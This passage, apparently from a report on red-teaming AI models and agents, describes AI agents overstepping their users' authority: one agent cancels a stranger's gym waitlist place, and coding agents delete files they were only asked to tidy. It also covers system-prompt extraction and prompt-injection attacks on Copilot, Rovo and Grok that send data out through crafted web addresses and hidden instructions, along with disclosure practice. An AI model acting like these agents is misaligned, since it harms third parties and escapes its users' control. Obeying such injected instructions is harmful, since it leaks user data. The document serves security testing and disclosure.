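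The researchers tested on new prompts how often the method was right when it assigned at least 90% confidence to an extraction. It was right more than 90% of the time for four of the five models in their main comparison, and about 80% of the time for the weakest, Alpaca-7B. They also checked translated extractions from Claude 3 against a version of its system prompt that Anthropic had made public. One extraction gave the current date as 13 March 2024, nine days later than the date in the published version. Training can't have supplied that date, so it is a good sign that the model was reading its instructions.

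The prompts in those experiments were mostly short, and the models are now old. Zheng and colleagues extended the approach in 2026 with an automated agent that questioned 41 commercial models. They counted an extraction as successful if the answers agreed closely enough both when the agent repeated a technique and when it switched to another. By this measure, extraction succeeded on all 41 models. Comparisons with the true text, where it was available, mostly supported the method. The extracted prompt for Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI had published, and text from part of Claude Code scored 0.94 against a version that other people had recovered by reverse-engineering the software. For two programs with public source code, the scores were 0.872 and 0.671.

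But answers can agree and still be wrong. In the same study, 11 of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, most often OpenAI. Six of them never named the right one, even when the researchers varied the technique. These models were consistently wrong, probably because their training data included text written by other companies' models. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures agreement rather than accuracy when there is no public original to compare against.

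Some of the 41 models may have had no developer's system prompt to reveal, because the researchers reached them through a service for programmers. Anthropic's published prompts, for instance, don't apply to its API. Claude Opus 4.5 still passed the consistency test, but it may have been giving a stable description of how it had learned to behave, with no hidden text behind it. The results fit this explanation, since 68% of the extractions contained only a basic identity and general principles such as being helpful and harmless, and only Grok produced its actual prompt text. A model could write the rest without having any instructions to copy.

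Agreement between separate answers is therefore much stronger evidence when the text is specific, like the codename in Bing Chat's instructions. Two answers that both say an assistant must be polite prove almost nothing. Even an unusual detail that appears in both could come from training data, so dates, recent changes and private details are the most useful things to compare.

Two texts can get a high similarity score even when their meanings are opposite. Li and colleagues compared an instruction telling an agent to access a user's calendar and summarise upcoming events with two other texts. One told the agent to refuse to do these things, and the other gave much the same instruction as the original in a different format. On a common measure of shared wording, where 100 is a perfect match, the refusal scored 84 and the reformatted instruction scored 27. The refusal also scored higher on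 a measure designed to compare meaning, by 97 to 87. Someone who checks a leaked procedure with these scores could accept a version that reverses its central rule, so a person should read the two texts side by side.

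## Agents that expose a weakness by pursuing a goal

A tester can expose a flaw by giving an agent a goal and watching how it uses its tools to pursue that goal, without asking it any questions about itself. If the agent makes a booking that the booking system should have refused, the booking system has a flaw, regardless of what the agent believes.

ZwillGen, an American law firm that also assesses AI systems, describes this approach in *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026). The firm's testers give the agent a goal and set limits on the test, but withhold some of the steps so that the agent has to work them out. They then block the obvious path and watch whether the agent asks for guidance, stops, or looks for a way round.

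### Preparing the test and blocking the route

An agent under test can delete files or send messages, so preparation matters more than it does for a chatbot. ZwillGen first settles which accounts and environments the test will use, which data is off limits, which actions are prohibited, when to stop, and how to escalate an urgent finding. It then maps the agent's tools, permissions, stored information and connections to other services. The firm says it often finds at this stage, before the test begins, that the agent can do more than the product team intended. For example, a feature for installing one piece of software may, when combined with other tools, let the agent run almost anything.

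The tester also needs to decide in advance which workarounds are legitimate. *AgentHeal* (2026) tests how web-browsing agents handle blocked pages. It prohibits solving a CAPTCHA on the user's behalf or extracting text from behind a paywall, but permits logging in with details the user supplies. Without a list like this, a tester can easily call the same workaround resourceful or unsafe depending on how it turned out.

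Some tests use a task with no valid solution. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) argues that any reported success on such a task must indicate an unintended shortcut. The check is useful, but the agent may instead have falsely reported success, or found a legitimate solution that the tester overlooked. The tester has to look at what the agent did to tell which happened.

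Agents are blocked often enough that their response is worth testing. *Permission Denied* (2026) put coding agents under a strict policy derived from American government security standards, and 675 of 2,051 runs had at least one operation denied. Runs that hit the block on outgoing network traffic averaged 10.5 denials, compared with 1.4 for runs that lacked a necessary privilege. The higher figure reflects persistence, but not necessarily an attempt to break the rules, since a program that automatically retries a failed download would also produce repeated denials.

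### Limits that exist only as instructions

ZwillGen's list of recurring findings starts with limits that exist only in the agent's instructions. If the instructions prohibit changing a file but the agent's account has permission to change it, the file is safe only as long as the model complies. Sometimes the agent can also edit the instructions. Quarkslab's customer relied on the same kind of guardrail, but the worst outcome in that case was disclosure.

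ZwillGen also finds that agents often have broader access than their work requires, and that tools receive passwords and access keys they don't need. Emails, web pages and messages from other agents can carry prompt injections. Human approval offers limited protection, because an agent can divide a serious action into steps that each look routine. A request to "cancel a reservation" looks harmless if the approval screen doesn't show whose reservation it is.

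All of this is plausible, and the Zenity test described earlier showed that an outsider could command an agent by email. But ZwillGen names no products, publishes no test logs and gives no counts, so "repeatedly observed" could mean three systems out of four or three out of forty. It therefore only asserts its findings, though a tester can use the method without accepting them.

### The gym booking

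In ZwillGen's one concrete example, taken from the news, an Australian asked an AI agent to book gym classes, and the agent cancelled another member's place on a waiting list. ZwillGen writes that the agent "independently" found a way to improve its user's position.

The earliest account is *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, a post by the user, Andrew Bird, who later deleted it. Bird writes that his agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, found that it could book classes months too early and cancel other members' reservations. He doesn't say that it cancelled any, and he doesn't mention asking it to move him up a list.

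The Australian broadcaster ABC News published those details on 10 August 2026. SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, which republishes a BBC report, dates the events to April and says that Bird used OpenClaw, software that lets people give a model tasks by chat message. Bird was fourth on the waiting list for a class. According to NDTV, he asked the agent whether it was possible to move him to the top. The Australian magazine Information Age quotes its reply: "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1". The agent added that the cancellation had worked and that Bird was now third. When he asked it to put the other person back, it replied that it couldn't.

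ZwillGen's version is therefore partly right. No account suggests that Bird told the agent to cancel anyone's place, but he had raised the subject of moving up. The reports differ on his exact wording, which affects what he authorised. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says he asked the agent to move him up, which is a request for action. If he only asked whether moving up was possible, he had authorised the agent only to answer the question.

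| What the agent did | What Bird had authorised | What the booking software should have done |
|---|---|---|
| Booked classes | This was the task | Accepted bookings within the gym's normal period |
| Booked months ahead | Booking classes, but apparently not breaking the gym's limit | Refused dates outside the period |
| Cancelled another member's place | At most, moving him up the list | Checked that the place belonged to the person cancelling it |

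An earlier test makes the agent's behaviour easier to believe. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026) tested the same software with some ambiguous instructions, and each time the agent filled the gaps with unsupported assumptions and took high-impact actions instead of asking. But the audit had only 34 cases across six areas, so few can have involved ambiguity.

All the evidence for the cancellation comes from Bird and his agent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* lists two reports, Bird's post and the ABC story, and only the ABC story describes the cancellation as having happened. A statement from the Australian Signals Directorate, or ASD (2026), a government intelligence and cyber-security agency, relies on the ABC report and adds no evidence. Information Age reports that many people were sceptical because Bird works for a company that sells AI products.

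The case is best treated as an unverified claim, though nothing in it is technically surprising. Bird could have demonstrated the flaw without making a stranger lose a place, by putting two of his own accounts on a waiting list and using one to remove the other. ZwillGen's test accounts serve this purpose.

### What a log can settle

The agent's message that the cancellation "actually went through" is a self-report, even though it concerns an action. The booking company's server log would be much better evidence, because it could show which account sent the request, which reservation it was for, when it arrived and how the server responded. A tester should also compare the waiting list before and after the request, because a server can return a success message without changing anything.

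A tester can't confirm from a log why the agent acted. The agent said it was testing, but models explain their own behaviour unreliably, so a tester should treat the stated reason as a guess and try to disprove it. The agent could have tested whether the software would let it cancel a stranger's place by picking someone behind Bird on the list. It picked someone ahead of him, which also moved him up. It may have been trying to move him up, or it may have taken the first entry, since the person it picked was also first on the list.

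A tester could distinguish between these explanations by running the same request many times on dummy accounts and shuffling the order of the names the software returns. If the agent nearly always cancels accounts ahead of the user, wherever they appear in the list, testing is not the whole explanation. If it cancels whichever account is listed first, the order probably matters more than the goal.

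ZwillGen recommends keeping the prompts, plans, tool calls, timestamps, logs, configuration changes and screenshots, and recording each change of strategy. The agent's plans and stated reasons are claims to check, so the tester also needs records that the agent didn't produce, and one source may not be enough. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) intercepted the commands that coding agents sent to the operating system. The agents could also read and edit files with built-in tools that bypassed this check, so the researchers could have missed an agent reading a private file. They therefore also collected each product's own stream of events and took a digital fingerprint of the files before and after each run.

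### Five hundred ordinary tasks

Qu and colleagues also provide figures, which ZwillGen does not. They tested four coding products on 500 ordinary tasks, in about 7,500 runs, and counted how often an agent went beyond what the user had authorised. In one task, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, and another held the only copy of the access details for a live system. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

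The researchers ran three of the models in all four products. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent overstepped:

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. The researchers attribute the difference to OpenHands tending to ask before continuing. OpenHands agents also completed more tasks (74.8% against 69.9% in Claude Code), so they didn't stay within bounds by doing less work. The model matters too, but its effect depends on the product. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest overstepping rate of the three models in Claude Code and the lowest, by a small margin, in Codex CLI.

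The agents ran with their permission checks switched off, so these figures are not rates for everyday supervised use. They are probably also somewhat too high. When people rechecked 50 runs, they found that the automatic scoring had caught every real violation, but about a quarter of the runs it flagged were false alarms. All the false alarms came from one type of scenario, which was also among the most often flagged in the three products with higher rates. They may therefore exaggerate the gap between products, but they would have to be far more common than in the sample to explain a difference as large as 27.7% to 1.1%.

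Each combination of product and model attempted each task once. A rate of 27.7% could therefore mean that the agent always fails on some tasks or that it sometimes fails on most of them. Distinguishing between these would require repeated trials of the same task.

Stating the limits in the prompt can change how often an agent oversteps them. Qu and colleagues wrote 76 tasks in two versions, identical except that one had a paragraph stating what the user had authorised. Removing that paragraph raised the share of runs in which Claude Code overstepped from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6, and from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6. The researchers had chosen these tasks by hand, and when they also varied the wording, files and other features, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. Even so, a tester who writes the limits into the prompt is testing whether the agent obeys a stated rule,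 whereas Bird's agent had to infer that it shouldn't cancel a stranger's place. To test for that inference, the tester has to leave the rule out of the prompt and enforce it in the test environment.

### Finding the part that failed

ZwillGen sorts failures into ordinary security flaws, unsafe model behaviour, faults in the orchestration and choices in the product's design. Orchestration is the software that connects the model to its tools and decides, for example, when to ask the user for approval. The categories overlap, but each calls for a different repair, and changing one part at a time can help to separate them:

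| Possible cause | How to check | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software flaw | Send the same request from a test account without the agent | Add the missing check |
| Model | Change the model and keep everything else | Further training, or another model |
| Orchestration | Keep the model and change the software around it | Fix how the software applies limits and asks for approval |
| Product design | See whether the failure occurs with every part working as intended | Narrower permissions, or clearer approval for irreversible actions |

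Labelling the logs can help sort a large number of failures. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) labels the source of the risk separately from the way the agent failed. One source it lists is an agent misunderstanding whether the user's wishes or the approval rules take priority. Such a label is a hypothesis about the cause, and testing it still requires changing the suspected part.

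In the gym case, people assigned blame without such tests. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the same thing could happen with any harness (the software around the model), and that the latest models from leading companies would usually refuse. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor at Australian Catholic University, pointed to OpenClaw's lack of strong guardrails. The results from the coding agents give her view some support, because the harness made a large difference even with the same model. But those agents did different tasks, and the comparison included neither Opus 4.6 nor OpenClaw.

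The ordinary software flaw is the easiest part to identify. If Bird's account is true, the server accepted a cancellation from someone who didn't own the place, and a member who knew how to send the request could have done the same without any AI. Bird writes that the agent compared the faulty operations with others in the same system that checked authorisation, which suggests that the developer left the check out of some operations by mistake. Adding the check would have protected the other member whichever model or agent software Bird used.

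## Reporting the flaw

A tester who finds a missing check like the one in the gym's booking software usually has to persuade the maker to add it. The standard procedure is coordinated disclosure, in which the tester reports the flaw privately and publishes it after the maker has fixed it or an agreed delay has passed. The delay keeps the details from attackers while users are exposed, and the prospect of publication gives the maker a reason to hurry. Many testers allow 90 days, a deadline popularized by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software.

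Security researchers reported all five of these flaws privately before they published, and got very different responses:

| Flaw | Reported | What the maker did | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot runs a prompt from a link | December 2025 | Made a partial change in February 2026 and a fix on 18 August | 18 August 2026 |
| Atlassian's Rovo runs a prompt from a link | 4 November 2025 | Paid a bounty on 6 January 2026 and fixed the flaw on 8 July | July 2026 |
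| Rovo obeys instructions hidden in a file | 23 May 2026 | Assigned a case number, then stopped replying | 5 August 2026 |
| Claude writes prohibited content | 17 April 2026 | Replied about account bans | 5 May 2026 |
| Grok sends out a user's data | 3 June 2026 | Acknowledged the report | August 2026 |

### How long the makers had

The December date for Copilot comes from Varonis. Techzine, which relays Ars Technica's account, gives November. Varonis's own date is probably better, but Microsoft took more than seven months by either date. It is less clear how long users were at risk. Microsoft's February change to the q parameter may already have broken the attack, but neither account mentions whether the link still worked in March.

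Anthropic had much less time, with 18 days between the report and publication. Mindgard got Claude to write the prohibited content by 7 February but didn't report it until 17 April, 69 days later. It wrote to an Anthropic user-safety address, as the company's disclosure page instructed. Anthropic replied as if Mindgard were writing about a ban on its account and pointed it to an appeals form. Mindgard explained the mistake the same day and asked Anthropic to pass the report to the right team. It warned on 22 April that it would publish, and published on 5 May. Mindgard's timeline lists no further reply from Anthropic.

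Neither company handled this well. Anthropic invites safety reports, so it should be able to recognise one. But Mindgard kept the finding to itself for nearly four times as long as the 18 days it gave Anthropic, and its timeline shows no attempt to reach anyone there another way. A short deadline is easier to justify when publication lets users protect themselves, for example by changing a setting, but the public can't do much about a model that may give a stranger instructions for making an explosive.

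The researchers at the security firm Adversa AI who reported the Grok flaw waited longer. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) says that they reported it to xAI on 3 June, followed up on 4 and 10 August, and had received no response. Security Affairs' *Zero-Click Grok Chat History Theft* (2026) and Cyber Security News (2026) both mention an initial acknowledgment. Cyber Security News adds that xAI gave no date for a fix and that the attack still worked on 19 August, 77 days after the report. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), published the next day, also says that Grok was still leaking data.

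Microsoft and Atlassian each had about eight months before publication of the link flaws, which they eventually fixed. The makers that stopped replying, or never gave a relevant reply, had between 18 and 77 days. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, and contracts may explain part of the difference, because bounty programmes commonly forbid publication without the company's permission. Still, a tester who hears nothing can't tell whether the company is working on a repair or never received the report, so a company that wants more time has a good reason to reply.

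The long waits also had a drawback. Under a 90-day deadline, Varonis would have published the Copilot flaw by the end of March and the Rovo link flaw in early February, months before either was fixed. Publishing then might have pushed the companies to fix the flaws sooner, or it might have given attackers a working link to use for months. Varonis reports no sign that anyone exploited the Copilot flaw, so waiting may have done little harm, but outsiders would have trouble detecting such an attack.

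### Two ways into Rovo

Rovo is the AI assistant in Atlassian's workplace software. It works across products such as Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which stores documents, and can connect to other companies' services. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes a flaw in Rovo much like the one in Copilot. A link could place a prompt in Rovo's chat and run it with the access of whoever clicked.

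Varonis asked Rovo to list its data sources only after finding that the link worked. Rovo named Jira, Confluence, the code store Bitbucket, Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft 365, relational databases, uploaded files, web pages and archives. Varonis calls this "an honest list", but it is a self-report and may describe what Rovo can connect to in general rather than what it could read in that organisation.

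Tests support part of the list. SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian's Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data* reports that the researchers extracted Confluence pages, Jira tickets and documents from SharePoint, a Microsoft 365 service. Neither account describes a similar test on Slack, Google Workspace or a database.

The researchers also examined Rovo's tools. Rovo described one, ResearchAgent, as able to browse websites in several steps by itself, and Varonis identified this as the way to get data out. Data certainly left Rovo, but this doesn't prove that ResearchAgent sent it. The fullest public record of the flaw, loacker's *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, doesn't mention ResearchAgent. It describes a prompt that asked Rovo to look at an image whose web address contained the stolen data.

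That record is on Bugcrowd, a platform that handles flaw reports for companies, and has the most precise dates of any of these cases. Atlassian received the report on 4 November 2025. It accepted the flaw and paid $6,000 on 6 January, then took another six months to fix it. The tester confirmed the fix worked, and the Bugcrowd report became public in July. Varonis published its account on 7 August after presenting the research at the DEF CON convention, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*.

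Two days earlier, another security firm, PromptArmor, had published a different attack. *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a user who uploads a file found online that contains hidden instructions, then asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo reads the tickets and related documents, adds their contents to an address on the attacker's server, and opens that address. The user sees only the suggested changes to the tickets. PromptArmor reports that the attack worked even when an administrator had switched off web search, because that setting did not disable Rovo's tool for opening web addresses.

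PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May, and Atlassian replied two days later with thanks and a case number. PromptArmor followed up on 4 June and 29 July but heard nothing. It published on 5 August, saying that Rovo was still vulnerable. The Hacker News (2026) found no update by 8 August and noted that neither report makes clear whether the July fix affected the file attack.

The two attacks started differently, but both ended with Rovo requesting a web address that contained stolen data. The Bugcrowd record describes the July fix only as stopping crafted links from running prompts. If Atlassian changed nothing else, instructions that reached Rovo by any other route could still have sent data out this way, and the file attack would have kept working. That is the simplest reading of the two reports, but it depends on PromptArmor having retested after 8 July, and PromptArmor's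 report doesn't date its last test. Nobody else has published a repetition of the attack with web search switched off.

Atlassian's reply to SecurityWeek was inconclusive. A spokesperson said the company was helping customers put protective controls in place and investing in "additional solutions". The spokesperson also said that a user must first give Rovo untrusted content containing an injection, called this "a class of attack that affects AI systems across the industry", and advised customers to check that content comes from a trusted source.

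SecurityWeek printed this statement in a story about the link flaw, which Atlassian had already fixed. But the statement doesn't mention a fix, and its description of a user supplying untrusted content fits the file attack better. It may be a general answer meant to cover both. The advice about trusted sources is also hard to follow. PromptArmor lists customer-support tickets among the places an attacker could hide instructions, and a company can't accept tickets only from people it trusts.

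Customers can still limit the damage. Varonis warns that they can't fully uninstall Rovo, but The Hacker News reports that administrators can block it for individual apps. If a site runs several Jira products, Rovo's search and chat remain available until the administrator blocks Rovo in all of them. There is a good argument for PromptArmor's decision to publish before a fix, because its readers could reduce their own risk. Companies that relied on the web-search setting also needed to know that it might not help.

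### What changes when the product is an AI service

An advisory for installed software names the affected versions, so customers can check their version and install an update. Copilot and Rovo run on their makers' servers, and users have no version number to check. The advantage is that a fix reaches everyone at once, but users can't refuse a change or see when it happened.

Outsiders can't inspect the fix either, so they have to repeat the attack, and this kind of retesting works best for link flaws. It is harder for the Grok attack, which Cyber Security News reports worked in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts. At that rate, five attempts in a row would fail about 8% of the time without a fix, and six about 5% of the time. With so few attempts reported, the true rate could be as low as 19%, and a tester would then need 15 straight failures to bring the chance of seeing them without a fix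 below 5%.

Even if the attack repeatedly fails, the maker may have blocked only the exact wording in the report. A tester should therefore also try paraphrases and other entry points, as PromptArmor's attack on Rovo suggests. The maker can help by describing in general terms what it changed, such as whether it filtered a phrase, retrained the model or removed a tool's access to the web.

Behaviour can also improve without any visible fix. Adversa used a related technique to jailbreak Google's Gemini and didn't report it, because Google's disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks. According to Security Affairs, Adversa found that the attack nevertheless worked much less often than it had in June. Google may have noticed the attack, or a routine update may have made it less effective by accident. If the improvement was accidental, another update could undo it.

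The Gemini result also shows that one technique can affect several makers. Language models learn from similar text and companies train them in similar ways, so a jailbreak found in one product often works in another. Products can also share design choices. Copilot and Rovo, for example, both accepted prompts from links. If a tester tells only one company and publishes once that company has a fix, attackers can try the method on all the others. To tell every company first, the tester has to find a contact at each and agree on a publication date with all of them, which is a lot to expect from a small firm.

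### Whether to publish the conversation

A bug in ordinary code can often be explained without a working attack. With an assistant, the conversation that proves the flaw is frequently also the attack, and anyone who can type can repeat it. Testers have drawn the line in different places:

| Report | What the tester published | What the tester held back |
|---|---|---|
| Rovo link flaw | The full working prompt and link | Nothing needed to repeat the attack |
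| Copilot link flaw | The form of the link and sample prompts | Most of the questioning |
| Claude | Several of the tester's messages, word for word | The dangerous output and much of the conversation |
| Grok | An explanation of the method | The working attack text |

The main argument for publishing a whole conversation is that readers can't judge an answer, such as Claude's claim about an output filter, without the questions that led to it. Other companies can also use the full record to test their own products.

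The main argument against publishing is that it helps attackers, who can move quickly. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Attackers Target Critical Atlassian Vulnerability Within Hours of PoC Publication* that in October 2026, attackers targeted a critical flaw in software that Atlassian's customers run themselves, within hours after someone published a proof of concept (a working example of the attack). Customers who hadn't yet installed an update were exposed.

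That risk is much smaller for a hosted product after a complete fix, because nobody is still running the old version. The researcher who published the Rovo prompt in July gave attackers little to use against Rovo, although they could adapt it for other assistants. Before a fix, users of a hosted product are worse off than users of installed software, because all of them are exposed and they have no update to install. Withholding details may also work better for hosted products. Attackers can often find a flaw in installed software by comparing the old version with the repaired one, but they can't do this with code that stays on the maker's servers.

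When deciding what to publish, testers should give more weight to whether the flaw has been fixed than to what kind of flaw it is, and they should judge each part of a conversation separately. They should leave a recipe for an explosive out of a public report even after the maker has fixed the model, because the recipe itself still works. They can publish the prompts that produced it once those prompts stop working. Questions about how a product's links work are rarely dangerous once the flaw is fixed.

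By this standard, Varonis chose the wrong details to publish. On the day of the fix, it published the form of the attack link and example prompts for stealing data, though readers didn't need them to believe the flaw was real. It left out most of the conversation with Copilot, which was the main evidence for its claims about meta-hacking and would have given attackers very little by then.

When a conversation is too dangerous to publish, a tester can put it in escrow by giving the complete record to a trusted third party, such as a university or a national cyber-security agency, that shows it only to approved reviewers. The tester can also publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. Reviewers can then confirm years later that the record is unchanged. The fingerprint can't prove that the conversation took place, because an invented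 transcript would have one too. The AI company's logs would be better evidence of that, if the company agreed to check them.

In trusted replication, an independent group receives the attack in confidence, runs it a fixed number of times on its own accounts, and publishes the number of successes without the prompts. This would answer more of a reader's doubts than escrow, because it tests the claim instead of preserving it. It has to happen before the fix, so the tester and the group need to arrange it while the maker is still working on a repair. The group would also need the maker's permission, or it could lose its accounts for breaking the rules on harmful content.

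A mock system like Quarkslab's avoids some of these problems, but a tester whose claim concerns one particular product still needs escrow or replication.

### Proposals and protections

The best-known proposal for reporting AI flaws is *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues from software security, machine learning, law and policy. They recommend standard flaw reports and rules for how researchers should behave while testing. They want AI makers to run disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and protect researchers from legal action. They also propose shared infrastructure, including a coordination centre, to pass each report to every company the flaw may affect.

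Each recommendation would have helped in at least one of these cases. A standard form marked as a safety report would have made Anthropic less likely to mistake Mindgard's submission for a complaint about a ban. A broader programme at Google would have given Adversa somewhere to send the Gemini result, and a coordination centre could have forwarded the technique to other makers.

PromptArmor got a case number within two days and then lost contact, and Microsoft was slow. These problems call for deadlines and named people who have to answer, since a better form wouldn't have prevented either one. A coordination centre could set a default publication date and extend it when a maker shows progress, so that testers don't each have to decide alone how long is fair.

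Testers also worry that a maker may sue them or suspend their accounts. Terms of service often prohibit the behaviour that a red-teamer has to try, and software that looks for misuse can't easily distinguish a tester from an attacker. A tester who loses an account can't check whether a fix works. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked companies to commit not to sue people or suspend their accounts for good-faith research.

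American law gives researchers only partial protection. In 2022, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring computer-hacking charges over good-faith security research, which it defined as testing done solely to find or correct a security flaw and in a way designed to avoid harm. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. It is also unclear whether getting a model to write something offensive counts as finding a security flaw. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research into AI bias and similar problems from the rules against circumventing digital locks. It concluded that the obstacles researchers described came from the companies' control of their platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change.

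The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) goes further, although signing it is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators of their most capable models who follow certain conditions. The code also lets a company delay publication for at most 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless the circumstances are exceptional. Mindgard's 18 days would fall well short of that limit. But these terms mainly concern evaluators to whom a company has given access, and they may not cover a firm that tests a public chatbot without asking.

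### Numbering flaws in hosted services

Administrators traditionally used CVE numbers to find out which updates they needed, so for years flaws in hosted services often went without one. The CVE programme now permits numbers for such flaws and has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. In 2024, Microsoft announced that it would assign CVE numbers to critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install.

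TechRadar reports that Microsoft gave all three parts of the Copilot attack a single CVE number. The Hacker News searched two public databases on 8 August and found no CVE number for either Rovo flaw. Atlassian does number flaws in software that customers run themselves. For example, its advisory on the flaw that attackers targeted in October is titled *CVE-2026-21589*. This contrast fits the older practice, but three flaws are too few to show Atlassian's policy.

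One argument against numbering flaws in hosted services is that administrators already receive far more advisories than they can read, and advisories that require no action take time away from those that do. Jailbreaks fit the numbering system especially badly because they may affect many products to different degrees and may never have a definite fix.

The Rovo case shows why a number can still be useful. Two firms published attacks on the assistant within three days of each other, and Atlassian's statement could refer to either. If each flaw had had a number, the company could have said which one it had fixed, and a customer could have asked about the other by number.

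## How severe and how general a finding is

A CVE number identifies a flaw but doesn't show how serious it is. Many findings about AI assistants never get a number or a severity rating, because the maker doesn't regard them as vulnerabilities. Makers define what counts as a vulnerability mainly in the rules of their bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reports.

### What counts as a vulnerability

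Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers $250 to $30,000 for flaws in the consumer assistant, and a report has to demonstrate an effect on security. OpenAI (2026) added a second programme to its existing one in March, for safety problems that don't qualify as security flaws. The two companies exclude much the same things:

| Finding | Microsoft's Copilot programme | OpenAI's programmes |
|---|---|---|
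| Jailbreak | No bounty, but Microsoft accepts reports of harmful content separately | Excluded from the public programmes |
| Leaked system prompt | No bounty | Not mentioned by name, though OpenAI pays for flaws that expose proprietary information |
| Invented secret or pretended code execution | No bounty when the model pretends to run code | Excluded as hallucination |
| Prompt injection | Eligible if it affects someone other than the attacker | Eligible if it hijacks a victim's agent at least half the time |

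The rule on hallucination comes from a 2024 version of OpenAI's security programme. Google excludes jailbreaks too, which is why Adversa didn't report its Gemini result. Anthropic's disclosure page lists a separate address for safety reports, which Mindgard used.

Other companies draw the line in roughly the same place. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. Prompt injection was in scope in 71% of cases, jailbreaking in 27% and hallucination in 17%. These percentages can't describe all 264 companies, because only 48 mentioned AI flaws at all. Another 96 had no way to report a flaw of any kind.

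Excluding system prompts is consistent with OWASP's advice that developers shouldn't treat them as secret. Microsoft states in its severity guide for AI systems that extracting a system prompt "is not considered to be a vulnerability". It does count extracting another user's confidential input as a vulnerability, and rates it Important, its second-highest level. A student who got Copilot to recite its rules today, as Kevin Liu did with Bing Chat in 2023, would not qualify for a bounty.

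Companies that pay for findings also have good reason to exclude invented secrets, because models readily make up passwords and directory listings, and paying for these would attract too many reports to review. But a reviewer who expects confabulation may dismiss a real leak. Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*, describes reporting that ChatGPT had shown him what looked like a stranger's medical data. The reviewer closed the report as "Not reproducible". OpenAI later reopened it, said that an internal review had validated an underlying technical problem, and paid him $2,000.

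Uzonyi writes that OpenAI confirmed the data was real, but his report also states that OpenAI did not confirm that the data was real or that the output contained personal information. OpenAI therefore confirmed a flaw, but not the leak as he describes it. His main recommendation holds up whether or not the data was real. He wants someone with access to the company's records to check such a report before anyone closes it, because an outsider can't tell a real person's file from an invented one.

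OpenAI's requirement that an injection work at least half the time excludes flukes, but it is a poor measure of danger. Adversa's attack on Grok worked in roughly 40% of attempts. An attack with that success rate would miss the threshold but still steal data from about two in five of the people it targeted.

Despite these exclusions, makers can still consider jailbreaks harmful. OpenAI runs a private programme that pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that defeats its whole set of biological safety questions. That is more than Microsoft's standard maximum for any Copilot flaw. According to the 2024 rules, safety problems in models are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". This is true of most jailbreaks and is a fair reason to handle them separately.

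Microsoft investigates some harmful content but gives it no severity rating. One test is whether the answer contains information that isn't widely available. Under that test, the importance of Mindgard's result with Claude would depend on how the hidden instructions compare with what anyone can find in a library or online, which readers can't judge.

### How Microsoft arrived at 8.8

Most published severity scores use CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Its base score combines eight ratings. Five describe the attack: where the attacker can launch it from, how complex it is, what access it needs, whether it requires a user to act, and whether it reaches beyond the vulnerable component. The other three describe the damage to confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (whether the data is still correct) and availability (whether people can still use the system).

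For the Copilot flaw that Varonis found by questioning the assistant, CVE-2026-24301, Microsoft rated the attack as possible over a network, low in complexity and open to anyone without an account, but dependent on an action by the user, here a click. It rated all three kinds of damage High. In version 3.1 of CVSS, High damage has the value 0.56, and the last four numbers in the second line below stand for the network, the low complexity, the lack of privileges and the click:

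Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) ≈ 5.87

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.84

The sum is 8.71, which CVSS rounds up to 8.8. If the attack had needed no click, the 0.62 would have been 0.85 and the score would have been 9.8.

Two of the three damage ratings, integrity and availability, are hard to explain, since Microsoft titled the advisory "Information Disclosure" and describes no other effect. The memory attack gives some support for a high integrity rating, because it let an attacker plant text that influenced later answers. But Varonis shows nothing that would stop people from using Copilot or reaching their data, so the availability rating has no similar support. Without it the score would be 8.1, and with confidentiality alone it would be 6.5.

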